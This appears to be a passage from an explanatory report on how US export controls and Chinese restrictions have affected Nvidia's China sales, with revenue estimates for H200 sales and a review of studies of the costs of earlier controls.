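- September 2025: The internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's RTX 6000D, according to the Financial Times.
- October 2025: China announced much broader rare earth controls, with case-by-case review for uses in advanced chips. It suspended them in November under the trade truce.
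- November 2025: Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips and to remove foreign ones from projects at an early stage.
- January 2026: Customs officers received instructions to keep out the H200, Reuters reported. Later that month Beijing approved some purchases, with conditions.

Nvidia could face a Chinese antitrust penalty for complying with US export controls. China approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, in 2020 on terms that included continued supply to Chinese customers. According to Game Industry Library's summary of Nvidia's annual report, regulators reached a preliminary finding that Nvidia broke those terms by complying with the US controls and selling China weaker products.

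China's mineral controls also affect companies that sell no AI chips. In November 2024 the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports could reduce American output by $3.4 billion, with chipmakers bearing a large part of the loss. That loss would be small relative to the American economy, but some of the affected companies would be unable to replace the minerals quickly. The rare earth controls did wider damage and briefly stopped some car production in 2025. But China imposed them in response to tariffs, so it would be wrong to attribute their whole cost to the chip rules.

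Beijing's public response to the three chip measures in the 2026 defence bill has been more restrained. Liu Chang, the spokesman for China's embassy in Washington, said that arbitrary damage to supply chains "serves no one's interest", according to Chow, but he announced no countermeasure.

### Which government stopped which sales

The US government caused Nvidia's H20 losses in spring 2025 by stopping sales of a chip it had previously allowed, while customers wanted more than Nvidia could ship. The lost revenue was about $10.5 billion over two quarters, according to Nvidia.

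After that, responsibility for the lost sales shifted largely from Washington to Beijing. The US government licensed some H20 sales that summer, and Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the company could sell as much as $5 billion of the chips in one quarter if geopolitical problems eased, Fortune (2025) reported. In the annual report for that fiscal year, Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* put total H20 sales under licence at about $60 million. Sales were low mainly because Beijing discouraged purchases, though Nvidia also blamed growing competition, according to Alpha Spread.

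The H200 followed much the same course at first. In February 2026 Nvidia had a licence to sell small amounts but had made no sales, and wrote that it did "not yet know whether any imports will be allowed into China". Its quarterly forecasts excluded revenue from data-centre processors in China. Nvidia then received $2.4 billion in such revenue in the quarter to October, about 2% of its total.

On 17 November 2026 Kress said that Nvidia would ship no more licensed chips of this generation to China and had left them out of its forecasts, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). The Chinese magazine saw this as a sign of caution under new management. Huang had resigned five days earlier, but was chief executive again by his Senate hearing in December. Betz (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that the US government had approved the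 exports. So neither government's formal rules fully explain the halt, although Nvidia was under intense political pressure in Washington that month.

The Blackwell chips are the clearest case of Washington alone closing a market. Nvidia said in November 2025 that it was "disappointed" it could not ship them to China, TrendForce reported. Nobody knows how many Beijing would have let in. The defence bill's ban would remove Nvidia's chance of getting a licence to sell these chips to China, but it would not reduce current revenue, because Nvidia has no such licence now.

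The two governments' decisions also affect each other. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said on television that the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chip, in order to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. The Financial Times later reported that his remarks had offended Chinese leaders and helped to prompt China's restrictions on the H20. Sales lost because China refuses a chip can therefore be partly the result of American actions, and no accounting method will separate the two causes exactly.

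### What a year of H200 sales would be worth

Suppose Nvidia sold China 580,000 H200s a year at $27,000 each. The price comes from early press reports, and the volume is about the most that BIS can have approved for Nvidia by May 2026.

580,000 × $27,000 = $15.7 billion

Nvidia's revenue for the fiscal year ending in January 2027 should be about $424 billion. This is the sum of three reported quarters and the company's $130 billion forecast for the fourth, which assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The H200 sales would equal 3.7% of the total. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose by $19.6 billion between the second and third quarters, which is more than the H200 sales would bring in.

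The result depends mostly on the volume:

| Assumption | H200s a year | Revenue | Compared with $424 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales continue at the autumn 2026 pace | 356,000 | $9.6 billion | 2.3% |
| Chinese companies buy everything BIS approved | 580,000 | $15.7 billion | 3.7% |
| Nvidia fills all the orders reported for 2026 | 2 million | $54 billion | 12.7% |

Nvidia would not keep all this money. If it paid the government's 25% share itself, and if making an H200 costs 25% of its price, in line with the company's overall margin, Nvidia would have about $13,500 left per chip. On 580,000 chips, that is $7.8 billion a year. Nvidia reported operating income of $77.5 billion in the latest quarter alone.

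Even this overstates the loss if Nvidia can sell the chips to someone else. Nvidia loses the whole sale when an H200 sits unsold in a warehouse, but very little when it uses the same memory and production capacity for an American order instead. The top row is probably the best guide to what Nvidia gave up by stopping shipments in November. The sales in the bottom row would have required a great many new chips, leaving fewer for customers elsewhere.

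### What studies of earlier controls found

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is the most useful study of the cost to American suppliers. It uses supply-chain records to identify the American suppliers of Chinese companies that became subject to US export controls, and tracks those suppliers' share prices and accounts.

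In the weeks after an announcement, an affected supplier's shares fell about 2.5% more than market movements would explain. The average supplier lost some $857 million in market value, and the losses totalled $130 billion. Affected suppliers also received less bank lending, made lower profits and employed fewer people. The study found no sign that these suppliers had replaced their Chinese customers with new ones in the United States or friendly countries.

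That last finding is the main reason not to apply the results directly to Nvidia. A supplier that can't replace a lost $100 million order loses the full amount, while one with a waiting list loses only time and any difference in price. Nvidia raised its commitments to buy supplies from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, secwatch.observer reported, which it would be unlikely to do if it were struggling to find customers. The $130 billion also measures what investors expected to lose, which may differ from what the companies later lost.

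An estimate of lost sales that assumes Chinese buyers will stop buying can be badly wrong for years. In October 2022 Lam Research, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, warned that the new controls would cost it $2 billion to $2.5 billion of revenue in 2023. A year later China accounted for 48% of its quarterly revenue, because Chinese factories were buying as many of the permitted machines as they could. Some of that was stockpiling, which brings sales forward and leaves fewer for later.

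The New York Fed study also found that American suppliers cut ties with Chinese customers that the controls did not target, apparently to avoid trouble. This finding fits Nvidia better, since its decision to stop sales for which it had licences looks similar. In November its board set up a standing committee on export controls. According to *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), Zhang Xiaorong, a technology researcher in Beijing, told the state-run Global Times that this might lead to "self-imposed restrictions" and the loss of the company's competitive edge. A Chinese state newspaper has an interest in saying so, but companies do often hold back from legal business when they can't tell exactly what the law allows.

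### Lost research money

Industry groups worry more about future products than about one year's sales. Chip companies spend heavily on design before they sell anything, so the groups argue that each lost market leaves less money to develop the next generation of chips. In 2021, the US Chamber of Commerce and the consultancy Rhodium Group estimated that losing the Chinese market entirely would cost the American chip industry $54 billion to $124 billion in output and put $12 billion of research spending and more than 100,000 jobs at risk.

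The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, modelled a complete break again in November 2025. It estimated that American chipmakers would lose $77 billion of sales in the first year and cut research spending by about $14 billion, or 24%. The result depends on the assumption that research spending falls roughly in step with revenue.

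Supporters of controls can point to Nvidia's accounts. Its research spending rose from about $12.9 billion in fiscal 2025 to $18.6 billion in fiscal 2026, the year it lost most of its H20 business. In the quarter to October 2026 it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, considerably more than its research spending for all of fiscal 2026. On these figures, Nvidia does not need sales to China to fund its next chip. If it had sold Chinese customers another $15 billion of H200s, much of the profit would probably have gone to shareholders too.

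The argument is much stronger for companies that depend more on China and have fewer other customers. Applied Materials, the largest American maker of chipmaking tools, said in October 2025 that the Affiliates Rule, which BIS has since suspended, would reduce its revenue by about $600 million, or some 2%, in the following fiscal year. Since 2022 the companies have faced a partial ban during a worldwide shortage of AI chips, a situation neither study models.

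### Lost developers and foreign rivals

Nvidia complains mainly about losing Chinese developers. Huang has said that half the world's AI researchers are Chinese. Nvidia warned investors that free, openly published AI models could reduce demand for its products if developers run them on competitors' hardware. Chinese laboratories publish many of the best such models, so a switch to Huawei's chips in China could influence which chips programmers elsewhere use.

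The security side replies that China wants its own chips and software whatever Washington does, and that Nvidia has other ways to keep developers. The company has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the website where many developers share and download open models. Nvidia reasonably argues that losing Chinese programmers would eventually hurt it, but that harm has not yet appeared in its sales outside China.

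When the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association said the rule risked "ceding strategic markets to our competitors". Chad Bown, a trade economist, had argued in *Export Controls* (2020) that when one country imposes controls alone, they tend to hurt its exporters while buyers find the same goods elsewhere.

Industry often cites satellites as an example. In 1999 Congress put commercial communications satellites under the strict rules for weapons exports. A European manufacturer then advertised satellites free of American parts, and American companies lost orders, though weak demand and better European products also contributed. Congress allowed looser rules in the defence bill for 2013, after more than a decade of complaints.

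The comparison holds only if a foreign supplier can offer a competing product. Europe already built good satellites in 1999. No foreign company outside China mass-produces an AI chip that rivals Nvidia's, and Huawei can't meet demand in China. So for now the security side has the stronger argument on AI chips. The argument is closer on chipmaking tools, because Japanese and Dutch companies make excellent machines, and some of the sales American toolmakers lose go to Tokyo Electron. That gives American toolmakers a reason to prefer the MATCH Act to controls on them alone.

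### Whether allies can rely on American supply

Customers in friendly countries also bear some of the cost. A data-centre company in Japan or Malaysia has to commit money to land, power and buildings years ahead, and the American rules on what it may install have changed several times in that period. When the Diffusion Rule divided the European Union into two tiers, the European Commission replied that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Operators that built for Chinese tenants face a more immediate risk, since they could lose their largest customer under the November 2026 rule.

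Doubts about the supply of American chips could, in principle, help Chinese sellers win customers. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use 3,000 Huawei chips by 2026. Her office withdrew the announcement the next day. The episode suggests that some governments want an alternative to American chips but worry about how the US government would react if they chose one.

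So far few customers have left. Companies based outside the United States and China bought about $47 billion from Nvidia in fiscal 2026, more than twice as much as Chinese companies did. Some of these buyers are Taiwanese firms that build servers for American clients, so actual foreign demand is smaller. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that in November 2026 Nvidia raised its growth forecast for the following fiscal year from 70% to about 75%, and that Kress said the company's supply agreements ran to the end of the decade.

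Customers may be placing those orders partly because they have nothing better to buy. Nvidia's sales don't show which customers are satisfied and which resent the rules but have no other supplier. That would become clear only when a rival had chips to offer. Washington could reduce the risk of losing resentful customers, without sending any more chips to China, by giving notice before it changes the rules for friendly countries and letting companies complete orders they have already placed.
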